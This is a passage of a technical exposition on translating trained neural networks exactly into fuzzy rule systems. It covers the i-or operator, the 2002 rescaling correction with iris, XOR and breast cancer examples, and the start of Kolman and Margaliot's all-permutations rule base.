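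Andersen and colleagues presented their version as more widely applicable, which is true when starting from a fuzzy system. It applies less well to trained radial-basis networks, because few have their centres on a grid. According to Jang and Sun, the usual practice is to find the centres by clustering, which puts them where the training examples gather, and to set each width by a rule of thumb such as the average distance to the nearest few centres. Networks trained this way fail the grid condition. They can meet the original five conditions, but only as sets of rules in which no two rules need share a fuzzy set. The claim that trained networks are fuzzy rule systems is about these ordinary networks, so the original version is the one that supports it.

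### Jang's reply

In a reply printed with the letter, Jang wrote that the 1993 paper covered only the "forward calculation", meaning how the model turns an input into an output, and made no claim about training. He and Sun had kept to this simpler question because there are many training methods, including gradient descent, genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, each with its own settings. He argued that once the equivalence of the two formulas was clear, anyone could work out how a particular training method would affect it.

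He conceded that the original paper had used a grid of shared sets and that training might break the equivalence in that case. To fix this, he proposed a scatter partition, in which each membership function belongs to only one rule. The adjustable parameters of the rules then correspond one-to-one with those of the network. Any change that training makes to a unit's centre, width or output weight also applies to its rule, so the two models remain equivalent.

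Jang and his critics were mostly answering different questions. Of the five claims made with the word "equivalent", he was defending equality, while their letter was about whether the match survives training. His remedy also amounts to accepting their extra condition, since no two rules in a scatter partition share a set. He did not treat this as a loss, and wrote that the 1993 paper was meant to remind people of the strong tie between the two fields when research combining them was still young. By 1998 he saw both kinds of model as members of a larger family of "local models" that can all be made equivalent under certain conditions. Another member is Nadaraya–Watson regression, a statistical method that predicts a value by averaging the known values of nearby examples, with more weight for closer ones.

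### What happens to the labels

After training, the network can still be translated into fuzzy rules that compute the same function, but the rules no longer share definitions of words like "hot". Each rule is correct on its own, but comparing rules can mislead. A reader who compares two rules containing "hot" might conclude that, in hot weather, humidity raises the speed from 60 to 90. In the trained fan network, part of that difference arises because "hot" is defined differently in the two rules.

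One response is to assign the words after training. Steele and Godjevac describe a method that Godjevac developed for networks that start from random values, where no operator has supplied any words. It begins with reference sets for labels such as "small" and "medium", together with hedges, which are modifiers such as "very" that change the shape of a set. The method then gives each trained Gaussian the label of the closest reference set. The resulting rules use a small common vocabulary, so they read like rules that a person wrote.

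But the labels fit only roughly, and the labelled rules no longer compute the network's function. Suppose the reference sets for the fan are the original ones, with centres at 30°C for "hot", 20°C for "mild", 70% for "humid" and 40% for "dry", all with a width of 10. Judged by their centres, the eight trained sets keep the labels they had before training. At 26°C and 50% humidity, the trained network gives a speed of 37.6. The labelled rules, which keep the trained conclusions but use the reference sets, give 43.4. Other researchers have since developed methods that merge similar sets or restrain them during training, which also changes the function.

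Numbers can replace the words without loss. "If the temperature is about 33, with a width of 8, and the humidity is about 74, with a width of 8, then the speed is 90" is exactly what the unit for hot and humid air computes, and "about 33" fairly describes its curve. With two inputs and four units, an engineer can learn from a list of such rules, because each one shows where a unit is active and what it contributes there. With fifty inputs, each rule is a list of fifty centres, all numbers the network already stored.

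## Sigmoid units as fuzzy rules: the 1997 theorem

A Gaussian unit splits into conditions on single inputs because the exponential of a sum is a product. The logistic function σ lacks this property, since σ(1 + 1) is 0.881 but σ(1) × σ(1) is 0.534. But Benítez, Castro and Requena proved in 1997 that a network with one hidden layer of logistic units, whose outputs are weighted sums, computes exactly the same function as some fuzzy additive system. Such a system adds up the outputs of the fired rules without dividing by their total strength. Each rule starts as a single condition on a unit's whole weighted sum, and a new logical operator then splits that condition into one per input.

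### One rule for each hidden unit and output

Let z_j be the weighted sum of hidden unit j, bias included. The unit's output σ(z_j) always lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve as the degree to which z_j belongs to a fuzzy set A. Benítez and colleagues write one rule for each pair of a hidden unit j and an output k:

If Σ_i w_ij x_i + τ_j is A, then y_k = β_jk.

The firing strength of this rule is σ(z_j). The additive system multiplies it by the consequent β_jk and adds the products over all the rules for output k, which gives Σ_j β_jk σ(z_j). This is the network's formula, so the two models give the same output for every input. A network with h hidden units and m outputs needs h × m rules. If an output has a bias, one more rule that always fires can supply it.

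Because σ rises toward 1 but never reaches it, no value of the sum belongs to the set A completely. To name the set, Benítez and colleagues therefore treated a membership of 0.9 as high enough. The logistic function reaches 0.9 at about 2.2, so they read "z is A" as "z is greater than approximately 2.2".

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, with no biases. The first hidden unit computes σ(2x_1 − x_2) and the second computes σ(x_2). At the input (1.5, 0.5) the weighted sums are 2.5 and 0.5, and the four rules give:

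| Condition | Firing strength | Conclusion for y_1 | Conclusion for y_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x_1 − x_2 is greater than approximately 2.2 | 0.924 | 80 | 10 |
| x_2 is greater than approximately 2.2 | 0.622 | −30 | 50 |
| Output (strength × conclusion, added up) | | 55.3 | 40.4 |

The rule with the conclusion −30 fires at 0.622 and takes 18.7 off the output, even though its sum, 0.5, is far below 2.2. Someone who read the rules without doing the arithmetic would probably miss this and expect y_1 to be about 80, because the sum for the rule with the conclusion 80 is 2.5, which is greater than 2.2. Even a logistic unit whose weighted sum is 0 passes on half of its output weight, so these rules always contribute something to the output, whereas a rule that begins "if the temperature is about 30" contributes nothing on a cold day.

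The number 2.2 is also a convention, and choosing a different one would not affect the output. Requiring a membership of 0.95 would turn the same curve into "greater than approximately 2.9", and requiring 0.75 would turn it into "greater than approximately 1.1". Mantas, Puche and Mantas (2006) use 0.75 when they name a similar set in *Extraction of similarity based fuzzy rules from artificial neural networks*.

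Benítez and colleagues call this construction trivial. The "if" part of each rule contains the hidden unit's entire weighted sum, so an expression like 2x_1 − x_2 is no easier to interpret in the rule than in the network. An ordinary fuzzy rule has a separate condition for each input. To get rules of that form, they had to split σ(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2) into one part that depends only on x_1 and another that depends only on x_2, and find an operation that combines them.

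### f-duality

None of the usual candidates works. For the sum 1 + 1, each part is 0.731 and the operation has to return 0.881. The minimum and the maximum (Zadeh's "or") both return 0.731. The product returns 0.534, and the probabilistic sum a + b − ab, another common "or", returns 0.928.

Benítez and colleagues worked out the right operation from a general idea that they called f-duality. Let f be a function that matches the members of one set with the members of another, one to one and with none left over, and suppose that the first set has an operation such as addition. The f-dual of addition is the operation ∗ on the second set for which

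f(x + y) = f(x) ∗ f(y) for every x and y.

There is always exactly one such operation. Any two members a and b of the second set come from exactly one x and one y, so the only possible value of a ∗ b is f(x + y). In practice one undoes f, adds, and applies f again:

a ∗ b = f(f⁻¹(a) + f⁻¹(b)).

People who used logarithm tables multiplied two numbers this way, by adding their logarithms and looking up the number whose logarithm was the sum. When f is the exponential, the dual of addition is therefore multiplication, which is why the product was the right t-norm for Gaussian units.

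With the logistic function as f, the calculation goes through odds. If a = σ(x), then 1 − a = e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x)), and dividing one by the other gives a/(1 − a) = e^x. Likewise b/(1 − b) = e^y when b = σ(y). Multiplying the two odds gives

[a/(1 − a)] · [b/(1 − b)] = e^x · e^y = e^(x+y),

and e^(x+y) is the odds of σ(x + y). To turn odds r back into a degree, one computes r/(1 + r). The result is

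σ(x + y) = σ(x) ∗ σ(y), where a ∗ b = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

Benítez and colleagues named this operation interactive-or (i-or). For the sum 1 + 1 it gives 0.534/(0.534 + 0.072) = 0.881, as required. The same argument applies to more than two inputs. Mantas and colleagues give the general formula, which is the product of all the degrees divided by the sum of that product and the product of their complements.

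I-or gets its algebraic properties from addition. The order and grouping of the conditions don't matter, just as they don't matter in a sum. Combining a degree with 0.5 leaves it unchanged, because σ(0) = 0.5 and adding 0 changes nothing. Combining a with 1 − a always gives 0.5, because if a = σ(x), then 1 − a = σ(−x), and x and −x add to 0.

The paper presented i-or as a new operator, but fuzzy logicians were already using the formula. Mantas and colleagues identify it as the symmetric sum, and Silvert had published a study of symmetric summation as a class of fuzzy operations in 1979. Moraga and Temme (2002), in *Functional Equivalence between S-neural Networks and Fuzzy Models*, also use symmetric summation to interpret the activity of artificial neurons as fuzzy if-then rules, for a family of activation functions they call S-functions.

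The definition of f-duality does not depend on the logistic function, so others could reuse it. *Extended neuro-fuzzy models of multilayer perceptrons* (2004) applies it, together with i-or, to prove that a modified sigmoid network equals a kind of fuzzy system. *A generic fuzzy aggregation operator* defines an operator directly from a network's activation function, which generalises several of the exact translations. The method requires a function that never gives two different sums the same value, so it does not work for a hard step from 0 to 1. With a hard step, the sums 1 and −3 produce the outputs 1 and 0, and so do the sums 3 and −1, but the first pair adds up to −2 and the second to 2. The outputs 1 and 0 would therefore have to combine to 0 in one case and to 1 in the other.

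### Neither "and" nor "or"

Benítez and colleagues explain i-or by comparing it to two referees judging a scientific paper. A few values show how the comparison works, with 1 as full approval, 0 as outright rejection and 0.5 as no opinion:

| Referee A | Referee B | i-or | Minimum ("and") | Maximum ("or") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
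| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Two favourable referee reports make a stronger case together than either makes alone. A neutral report does not change the strength of the case, and a favourable report cancels an equally unfavourable one.

I-or is neither an "and" nor an "or". An "and" is never truer than its least true condition, but i-or turns 0.9 and 0.9 into 0.988. An "or" is never less true than its truest condition, but i-or turns 0.1 and 0.1 into 0.012. I-or is also not a t-norm, because a t-norm must leave a degree unchanged when combining it with 1, and the value that does this under i-or is 0.5.

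Mantas and colleagues place i-or in a wider class of operators called uninorms, whose neutral degree can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Their example is the overall quality of a car, judged from features such as security, comfort and acceleration. Under a t-norm, one bad feature is enough to give the car a low rating, while under an "or", one good feature is enough to give it a high rating. A uninorm combines the shortcomings into one low value and the advantages into one high value, which then offset each other. The neutral degree of i-or is 0.5, so it behaves much like "and" when all the degrees are below 0.5, like "or" when they are all above it, and as a compromise when they are mixed. Moraga and Temme likewise describe their rules as suited to "compensating systems".

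The same arithmetic appears in probability. Suppose a hypothesis starts at even odds, and each of two independent pieces of evidence would by itself raise its probability to 0.9. Together they raise it to 0.988, because independent evidence multiplies the odds. This makes i-or a sensible way to weigh evidence, and it explains why many weak conditions can add up to near certainty. If ten conditions each hold to degree 0.6, i-or gives 0.983, where the minimum would give 0.6 and the product 0.006. But a rule whose conditions add up like evidence differs from the rules that Mamdani's operators wrote. A rule that begins "If the temperature is hot and the air is humid" requires both conditions, but when i-or replaces "and", no single condition has to hold.

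### From weights to conditions

With i-or, the condition on a weighted sum splits into a condition for each input. For a unit with two inputs and no bias,

σ(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2) = σ(w_1 x_1) ∗ σ(w_2 x_2).

Each part now depends on a single input, and the weight determines how it is worded. If the weight w is positive, σ(wx) reaches 0.9 at x = 2.2/w, so the condition reads "x is greater than approximately 2.2/w". If the weight is negative, σ(wx) equals 1 − σ(|w|x). In fuzzy logic, 1 minus a degree is the usual "not", so the condition reads "x is not greater than approximately 2.2/|w|". A weight of zero gives 0.5 for every value of x, which has no effect under i-or, so that input drops out of the rule. Applying the same split to every hidden unit gives the full theorem. This changes the "if" parts of the rules but not their number or consequents.

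The unit with weights 2 and −1 from the earlier network becomes the condition

x_1 is greater than approximately 1.1 i-or x_2 is not greater than approximately 2.2.

At the input (1.5, 0.5), the condition on x_1 holds to degree σ(3) = 0.953 and the condition on x_2 to degree σ(−0.5) = 0.378. I-or combines them as

(0.953 × 0.378) / (0.953 × 0.378 + 0.047 × 0.622) = 0.360 / 0.389 = 0.924.

The unit itself computes 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5, and σ(2.5) is also 0.924, so the equality holds exactly, apart from rounding.

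The words fit much less well. The value 0.5 is plainly not greater than 2.2, so most people would call the condition on x_2 true, but it is true only to degree 0.378, and 0.5 is "greater than approximately 2.2" to degree 0.622. The mismatch arises because the set is named after the point where σ(x) reaches 0.9, which is 2.2. The curve passes 0.5 at zero and does not fall to 0.1 until −2.2, so "not greater than approximately 2.2" reaches 0.9 only when x_2 falls to −2.2. Between −2.2 and 2.2, the condition and its negation are both partly true. By the same naming rule, "not greater than approximately 2.2" could be called "less than approximately −2.2". The two phrases have the same membership function, but in ordinary speech only the first is true of the numbers between −2.2 and 2.2.

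More inputs show how the two conditions trade off:

| Input (x_1, x_2) | x_1 is greater than approx. 1.1 | x_2 is not greater than approx. 2.2 | i-or, and the unit's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.5) | 0.953 | 0.378 | 0.924 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1.5, 5) | 0.953 | 0.007 | 0.119 |
| (5, 5) | 0.99995 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| (−1, −4) | 0.119 | 0.982 | 0.881 |

At (5, 5) the condition on x_2 is almost completely false, yet the rule fires at 0.993 because x_1 is large enough to outweigh it. Raising the degree of the condition on x_1 from 0.953 to 0.99995 moves the result from 0.119 to 0.993. Because i-or multiplies odds, it responds strongly to tiny differences near the ends of the scale, and these two degrees have odds of about 20 and 22,000. Rounding both to "true" loses the difference that determines the result.

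Mantas and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with labels when they translated networks with this operator. They invented two comparatives, "larger" with the subscript OR and "smaller" with the subscript AND, and explained that each is valid only inside the combination named in its subscript. This is more careful than the plain wording of 1997, but a word that is valid only inside one operator no longer has the ordinary meaning that linguistic labels were supposed to give the rules.

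### How biases enter

A bias is a constant term in the weighted sum, so it adds one more degree to the combination:

σ(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + τ) = σ(w_1 x_1) ∗ σ(w_2 x_2) ∗ σ(τ).

The degree σ(τ) is the same for every input. Mantas and colleagues treat each hidden unit's bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. The equality still holds, but the rule gains a condition that does not concern the object being examined.

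Because the other conditions leave out the bias, they also depend on where each input's scale has its zero. Suppose a unit takes a temperature in degrees Celsius with a weight of 0.1 and a bias of −2, so it outputs 0.5 at 20°C. The condition on temperature is "greater than approximately 22°C". If an engineer converts the data to Fahrenheit and changes the weight to 0.0556 and the bias to −3.78, the unit gives the same output at every temperature. But the condition becomes "greater than approximately 39.6°F", which is about 4°C, 18 degrees Celsius lower than before.

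One remedy is to fold the bias into the temperature condition and use the curve σ(0.1x − 2), which reaches 0.9 at 42°C whichever scale the engineer uses. This settles the matter for a unit with one input. With several inputs, someone has to decide which condition absorbs the bias, and the mathematics gives no guidance. If the unit with weights 2 and −1 had a bias of −2, for example, its rule could take either of these forms:

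- x_1 is greater than approximately 2.1 i-or x_2 is not greater than approximately 2.2.
- x_1 is greater than approximately 1.1 i-or x_2 is not greater than approximately 0.2.

Both versions equal the unit exactly, as would any other way of dividing the bias between the two conditions. At (1.5, 0.5) the degrees are 0.731 and 0.378 in the first version and 0.953 and 0.076 in the second, and both pairs combine to 0.622. The thresholds in such a rule therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice about how to divide the bias. A doctor who took "greater than approximately 2.1" as a finding about x_1 would be misreading the rule, because the network contains no such threshold.

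### A different reading of the S-curve

Duch (2004), in *Uncertainty of data, fuzzy membership functions, and multi-layer perceptrons*, also gives the identity σ(x + y) = σ(x) ∗ σ(y) and calls the 1997 operator interesting. But he objects that neither Benítez and colleagues nor Moraga and Temme show why sigmoid functions matter. An operator can be found to fit almost any activation function, so the existence of i-or is no reason to think that an S-shaped curve means anything.

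Duch's explanation starts with a yes-or-no rule and an imprecise measurement. Suppose a cinema admits people who are at least 16, but the attendant can only estimate their ages by looking. If the estimate is 16 and errors in either direction are equally likely, the rule "the true age is at least 16" has about an even chance of being true. The chance rises towards 1 for higher estimates and falls towards 0 for lower ones, so plotting it against the estimate gives an S-shaped curve. Duch shows that other plausible assumptions about the error also give S-shaped curves. If the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a logistic function with a slope of 1.7 matches the exact curve to within 1%.

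On this reading, the standard logistic σ(z) is close to the probability that a quantity is greater than 0 when someone has measured it as z with a typical error of about 1.7. This description is more natural than "greater than approximately 2.2" because it puts the boundary where the curve crosses 0.5. It also suits the worked unit better. Independent errors of about 0.76 in each input would produce an error of 1.7 in 2x_1 − x_2, so the unit's output is roughly the probability that x_1 is more than half of x_2. The output is 0.5 whenever x_1 is exactly half of x_2, as at (0, 0), (1, 2) and (5, 10), and nothing special happens at x_1 = 1.1 or x_2 = 2.2. Splitting the sum into separate conditions replaced this comparison between the inputs with a threshold for each one.

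Duch's reading has limits too. Training does not ensure that the implied measurement error of 0.76 is related to the instruments that produced the data. A statement about 2x_1 − x_2 is easy to put into words only because it has two inputs. With thirty inputs in different units, "the weighted sum is probably greater than 0" is as hard to interpret as the trivial rules of the 1997 paper. Duch warns that fuzzy rules quickly become harder to understand as the rule set grows and as the membership functions and the operators that combine them become more sophisticated.

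### The two conclusions of 1997

Benítez and colleagues concluded from the theorem that neural networks should "no longer be seen as black boxes", because every network of this class can be interpreted as a set of fuzzy rules. They also concluded that the translation provides an automatic way to acquire knowledge. Mamdani's controller had needed experienced operators, which not every task has. With the theorem, an engineer can train a network on examples and convert it into rules by formula. The sign of each weight determines whether its condition contains a "not", the size of the weight sets the threshold 2.2/|w|, and the output weight becomes the conclusion.

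The conversion is automatic, needs no search or approximation, and takes a computer almost no time. But as with radial-basis units, the rules only restate numbers that the network already stored, since each threshold is an input weight in another form. The formula can also produce a threshold outside the range of values that the input takes. This fault affected the paper's own rules for classifying iris flowers and led to a correction in 2002.

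The theorem does not by itself establish the conclusion about black boxes, and later work on exact translation did not treat that conclusion as settled. Mantas and colleagues, who were at the University of Granada like Benítez's group, write that rules of this kind are complex to understand because they have one condition for every pair of input and hidden unit. Their paper, published nine years after the theorem, opens by describing neural networks as black boxes, as does *A generic fuzzy aggregation operator*, which extends the method.

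## Rules outside the range of the data, and the 2002 correction

Benítez and colleagues tried their formula on a network that classifies iris flowers, and one of the resulting rules contains the condition "sepal-width is not greater than approximately 137.500". The flowers come from a standard data set of 150 irises from three species, which gives the length and width of the petals and sepals (the outer parts of the flower, around the petals) in centimetres. The widest sepal in the set measures 4.4 cm.

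The number 137.5 comes from the formula for naming fuzzy sets, which puts the threshold at 2.2/|w|. A threshold of 137.5 corresponds to a weight of −0.016, and the minus sign adds the "not" to the condition. Weights closer to zero give larger thresholds. Training had left sepal width with almost no influence on this hidden unit, so the formula produced a threshold far larger than the width of any real sepal.

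Influential inputs can also have thresholds that the data never reach. This happens whenever the weight times the input's largest value is less than 2.2. A weight of 0.4 on sepal width would give "greater than approximately 5.5", which no flower in the set satisfies. Yet going from the narrowest sepal (2.0 cm) to the widest would add 0.96 to the weighted sum, enough to raise the unit's output from 0.5 to 0.72. A rule can even fire almost fully when every input is below its threshold. If ten inputs each add 1 to the weighted sum, each condition holds only to degree 0.73, but i-or, the operator that joins the conditions, combines the ten degrees into 0.99995.

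### "Almost one" or about a half

Five years later, Castro, Mantas and Benítez took up the problem in *Interpretation of artificial neural networks by means of fuzzy rules* (2002). They remarked that the condition on sepal width is always "almost one", meaning almost completely true. That is right in ordinary English, since no iris has a sepal anywhere near 137.5 cm wide.

By the 1997 definition, a sepal of width x is "greater than approximately 137.5" to degree σ(0.016x) and "not greater" to degree 1 − σ(0.016x). The degree of "not greater" is 0.492 for the narrowest sepal and 0.482 for the widest. The condition is therefore about half true for every sepal, and the remark is wrong if the fuzzy set contains only the weight.

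The remark could be correct if the fuzzy set included a bias. With a bias of about 2.3 and a weight of about −0.033, the condition would still be "not greater than approximately 137.5", and it would hold to degree 0.9 for every flower. But the 1997 formula for thresholds uses only the weight and treats the bias as a separate condition.

The difference matters because i-or multiplies odds. A condition that always held to degree 0.99 would multiply the odds of the rule's firing strength by 99 for every flower, while a condition at 0.49 multiplies them by about 0.95, which hardly changes them. Castro and colleagues were right that the condition is uninformative, since it varies so little that sepal width can never change this unit's output by as much as 0.01. But anyone who took "almost one" literally would calculate a very different firing strength.

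### Rescaling the conditions

Castro and colleagues wanted rules "in accordance with the domain of the input variables" that still reproduced the network exactly. Their method rescales the input ranges in the rules' conditions and builds the opposite rescaling into a new operator that replaces i-or.

The algebra is short. Choose a number r greater than 1 and multiply every weight in the unit by it. Input x_i now satisfies its condition to degree σ(r·w_i·x_i), and the threshold shrinks from 2.2/|w_i| to 2.2/(r·|w_i|). The weighted sum has become r times too large, so the operator has to divide it by r again. Exact equality leaves only one operator that can do this:

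a_1 ⊛ a_2 ⊛ … ⊛ a_n = P^(1/r) / (P^(1/r) + Q^(1/r)),

where P is the product of all the degrees and Q is the product of their complements, 1 − a_i. Like i-or, it multiplies the odds of the conditions, but it then takes the r-th root of the result. With r = 1 it is i-or.

The unit with weights 2 and −1 from the previous section provides a check. With r = 2, its rule becomes "x_1 is greater than approximately 0.55 ⊛ x_2 is not greater than approximately 1.1"; the thresholds were previously 1.1 and 2.2. At the input (1.5, 0.5), the two conditions hold to degrees σ(6) = 0.998 and σ(−1) = 0.269. Their odds are e^6 and e^(−1), which multiply to e^5, and the square root is e^2.5. Odds of e^2.5 correspond to a degree of 0.924, which equals the unit's output.

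All the conditions in a rule have to share one value of r. If each input had its own factor, the operator would need to know which degree came from which input, and the order of the conditions would matter. A shared factor can bring every threshold below the largest value of its input, but it shrinks all of them in the same proportion, including those that were already sensible. Suppose the iris unit also gave petal length a weight of 0.55 (the real rule had other weights). Bringing 137.5 down to 4.4 takes a factor of 31.25:

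| Input | Range in the data | Threshold with i-or | Threshold with r = 31.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal width | 2.0 to 4.4 cm | 137.5 cm | 4.4 cm |
| Petal length | 1.0 to 6.9 cm | 4.0 cm | 0.13 cm |

Before rescaling, the threshold for petal length fell in the middle of the data, near the boundary between two species. After rescaling, it is smaller than every petal length in the data, so every flower meets the condition on petal length, the more useful measurement. No choice of r puts both thresholds within the ranges of their measurements, because the first is 34 times the second.

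The equality still holds in exact arithmetic, because the degrees for a 3 cm petal and a 6 cm petal differ, though only many decimal places in. It fails in ordinary double precision, where the degree to which a petal satisfies the rescaled condition is stored as exactly 1 for any petal longer than about 2.1 cm. A program that works from the stored degrees can then no longer use petal length to distinguish the two species with longer petals. Mantas and colleagues, whose 2006 method also multiplies the inside of a logistic function by a constant, advise keeping that constant only "moderately high" because computers have limited precision.

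A simpler fix for the iris rule is to delete the condition on sepal width and add its typical contribution, about −0.05, to the bias. This would change the unit's output by less than 0.005 for any flower in the set. But the rule would no longer equal the network exactly, and exactness was the point of the 1997 and 2002 papers. In 2006 Mantas, who co-wrote the 2002 paper, divided ways of explaining a network into those that approximate it with something simpler and those that describe it exactly. He put the 1997 and 2002 methods in the exact group, which he said offered the "same comprehension, but with other words".

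### Buying a car with the new operator

Castro and colleagues illustrate the operator with the decision to buy a car. Suppose a buyer rates a car's price and comfort at 0.9 each and its fuel use at 0.2, where 0.5 means indifference. The odds of 9, 9 and 0.25 multiply to 20.25. With i-or, the case for buying is 0.95. With r = 3, the operator takes the cube root of that product, 2.73, and the case is 0.73.

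The operator is commutative, so the buyer can list the features in any order. Unlike i-or, it is not associative, so the buyer has to combine all the features at once. Merging price and comfort into one score and then combining that score with fuel use would apply the cube root twice and give 0.51 instead of 0.73.

The value 0.5 is neutral in that a feature with that rating doesn't affect the result. Its odds are 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so the buyer can ignore it. But this neutrality is weaker than under i-or, where combining any degree with 0.5 returns that degree. With r = 3, combining 0.9 with 0.5 returns 0.68, because the cube root still applies to the 0.9.

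With the root, favourable ratings still reinforce one another, as they do under i-or, but only while r is small compared with the number of conditions. With the factor of 31.25 that the iris rule needs, four conditions that each hold to degree 0.99 combine to only 0.64, whereas a botanist would expect the rule to fire almost fully. Since each unit can need a different factor, the botanist may also have to learn a different version of the operator for each rule. Mantas's later paper, *A generic fuzzy aggregation operator* (2008), lets engineers choose among several standard operators.

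The rescaling changes the thresholds, but each curve still crosses 0.5 at an input of zero. Widths and lengths are never negative, so a "not greater than" condition can never be more than half true of them, whatever the threshold. Before rescaling, a sepal 3 cm wide was "not greater than approximately 137.5 cm" to degree 0.49. After rescaling, the same sepal is "not greater than approximately 4.4 cm" to degree 0.18. The new threshold is realistic, but the wording suggests a high degree of truth, and the rescaling has lowered it.

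### Biases as default values

The 1997 translation turned a hidden unit's bias into an extra condition that holds to the same degree for every input, which is odd in a rule. Castro and colleagues interpret the bias as a default value. If every other condition holds to degree 0.5, the inputs give no evidence either way, and the rule fires at its default strength σ(τ), where τ is the bias. The conditions on the inputs then raise or lower this strength. A bias of −3 gives a default of 0.05, so the rule barely fires until the inputs supply considerable evidence. In terms of odds, the default works like the probability assigned to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence.

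An output bias can be read the same way, as a rule with no conditions. Its conclusion is the answer the system gives when the other rules add nothing. Mantas and colleagues kept this interpretation in 2006. In their network for diagnosing diabetes, an output bias of −0.5 makes "no diabetes" the answer unless the other rules outweigh it.

This default improves on leaving the bias unexplained and is probably the most useful idea in the 2002 paper for someone trying to read a rule. But it describes the case in which every input is zero, and zero may not mean "no evidence". No iris, for example, has petals and sepals of zero length. The default can also depend on the units of measurement, as the thresholds do. The temperature unit from the previous section has a default of 0.12 in degrees Celsius and 0.02 in degrees Fahrenheit.

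Subtracting the average from each input before training, or adjusting the bias to match afterwards, solves this. If the average temperature is 25°C, the default becomes 0.62 on either scale and is the firing strength on an average day. A reader therefore needs to know how the engineer prepared the data to interpret a default.

### XOR

Castro and colleagues applied the method to XOR, a standard small test for neural networks. The output should be 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single logistic unit can't compute this because no straight line separates the two kinds of case, but a network with two hidden units can.

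A network with invented weights shows what the method changes. Both hidden units multiply each input by 2. One has a bias of −1 and an output weight of 4.16, and the other has a bias of −3 and an output weight of −4.16. The output bias is −0.92. With i-or, each condition reads "greater than approximately 1.1", which an input of 0 or 1 can never satisfy. With r = 2 the threshold drops to 0.55, between the two possible values, and the rules become:

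- If x_1 is greater than approximately 0.55 ⊛ x_2 is greater than approximately 0.55, then 4.16 (default firing strength 0.27).
- If x_1 is greater than approximately 0.55 ⊛ x_2 is greater than approximately 0.55, then −4.16 (default firing strength 0.05).
- In every case, −0.92.

The new threshold is much easier to accept. An input of 1 now satisfies the condition to degree 0.98 instead of 0.88. But an input of 0 still satisfies it to degree 0.5, although 0 is not greater than 0.55.

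The conditions of the two rules are identical, and their conclusions are opposite. Without the defaults they would look like a contradiction that cancels itself out. The defaults are what make the network work:

| Input | Strength of the rule for 4.16 | Strength of the rule for −4.16 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither input is 1 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0 |
| One input is 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Both inputs are 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0 |

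The rule with the higher default responds strongly when one input is on, and the other rule catches up when both are. The gap is largest in the middle row. Someone who already knows XOR can follow this, but no rule contains the idea of "exactly one", and a person who didn't know the answer would have to calculate every case to find it. A list of the four cases and their answers would be shorter than the rules. Other weights that solve XOR would give different thresholds and defaults, so these particular numbers describe one trained network and are little help in understanding the problem.

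### Breast cancer

XOR has only four cases, so it can be understood without a network. The breast cancer example is closer to the use that Benítez and colleagues proposed in 1997, which was to acquire knowledge automatically from trained networks. The network has nine inputs and two hidden units, and it correctly classifies 450 of 457 training examples (98.468%). The method turns it into two rules with nine conditions each.

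There are only two rules, but each is long, and together they contain as many numbers as the network. The network has 18 input weights, two hidden biases and two output weights, and the rules have 18 thresholds, two defaults and two conclusions. To apply the rules to a patient, a doctor would have to find 18 degrees of membership, combine each set of nine by multiplying odds and taking a root, and then weigh the two conclusions against each other.

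Without doing that arithmetic, a doctor could check the direction of each condition. If high values of some measurement made cancer more likely in both rules, the doctor could compare that with medical experience, and a conflict would cast doubt on the network. The check works only when the two rules agree. In the XOR network, raising x_1 from 0 to 1 raises the answer when x_2 is 0 and lowers it when x_2 is 1, and a measurement in the cancer network could behave the same way. The signs of the weights give the same information without translating the network into rules.

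Castro and colleagues report no accuracy on cases outside the training set. The rules give the same outputs as the network, so they are exactly as accurate as the network on new patients. With about twenty training examples per adjustable parameter, a collapse in accuracy on new cases would be surprising, but the training score can't show how much accuracy drops. A doctor would also want to know how many of the seven errors were missed cancers.

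Such a test was probably possible. A widely used breast cancer data set from the University of Wisconsin has nine inputs and 699 cases, and if the 457 examples came from it, more than 200 cases were left for testing. Mantas and colleagues reported a test in 2006 for their diabetes network, which also had two hidden units. The network was right on 77.60% of 576 training cases and 80.21% of 192 others.

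A good test score would show that the rules classify well, but not whether they teach anyone anything. Castro and colleagues left the final analysis of the cancer rules to a doctor, and their paper does not include a doctor's analysis.

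## Other exact translations: 2^m rules, or only two

The methods of 1997 and 2002 give each hidden unit its own rule, with one condition for every input. Two later translations, also meant to be exact, divide the network differently. Kolman and Margaliot (2005), in *Are artificial neural networks white boxes?*, wrote one rule for every combination of "positive" and "negative" hidden units, so a network with m hidden units becomes 2^m rules. A year later, Mantas and colleagues used only two rules for networks that sort cases into two classes, however many hidden units they have.

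### One rule for every pattern of signs

Kolman and Margaliot call their system the all-permutations rule base. It suits networks whose hidden units use the hyperbolic tangent,

tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z)),

an S-shaped curve like the logistic function, except that it runs from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 at z = 0. Such a network computes

f = a_0 + Σ_j a_j · tanh(y_j),

where y_j is the weighted sum of hidden unit j (bias included), a_j is the unit's output weight and a_0 is the output bias. The rules describe each y_j with two labels, "positive" and "negative". A network with two hidden units has four rules:

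- If y_1 is positive and y_2 is positive, then f = a_0 + a_1 + a_2.
- If y_1 is positive and y_2 is negative, then f = a_0 + a_1 − a_2.
- If y_1 is negative and y_2 is positive, then f = a_0 − a_1 + a_2.
- If y_1 is negative and y_2 is negative, then f = a_0 − a_1 − a_2.

Each unit adds its output weight to the conclusion when its sum is positive and subtracts it when the sum is negative. Each extra unit doubles the number of rules, so three units need eight rules and ten units need 1,024.

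### Why the weighted average equals the network

The proof starts with a single unit. Let "positive" be a Gaussian fuzzy set centred at +k and "negative" a Gaussian set centred at −k. Both have the width σ, which here is a standard deviation and has nothing to do with the logistic function σ(z):

positive(y) = exp(−(y − k)² / (2σ²))
negative(y) = exp(−(y + k)² / (2σ²))

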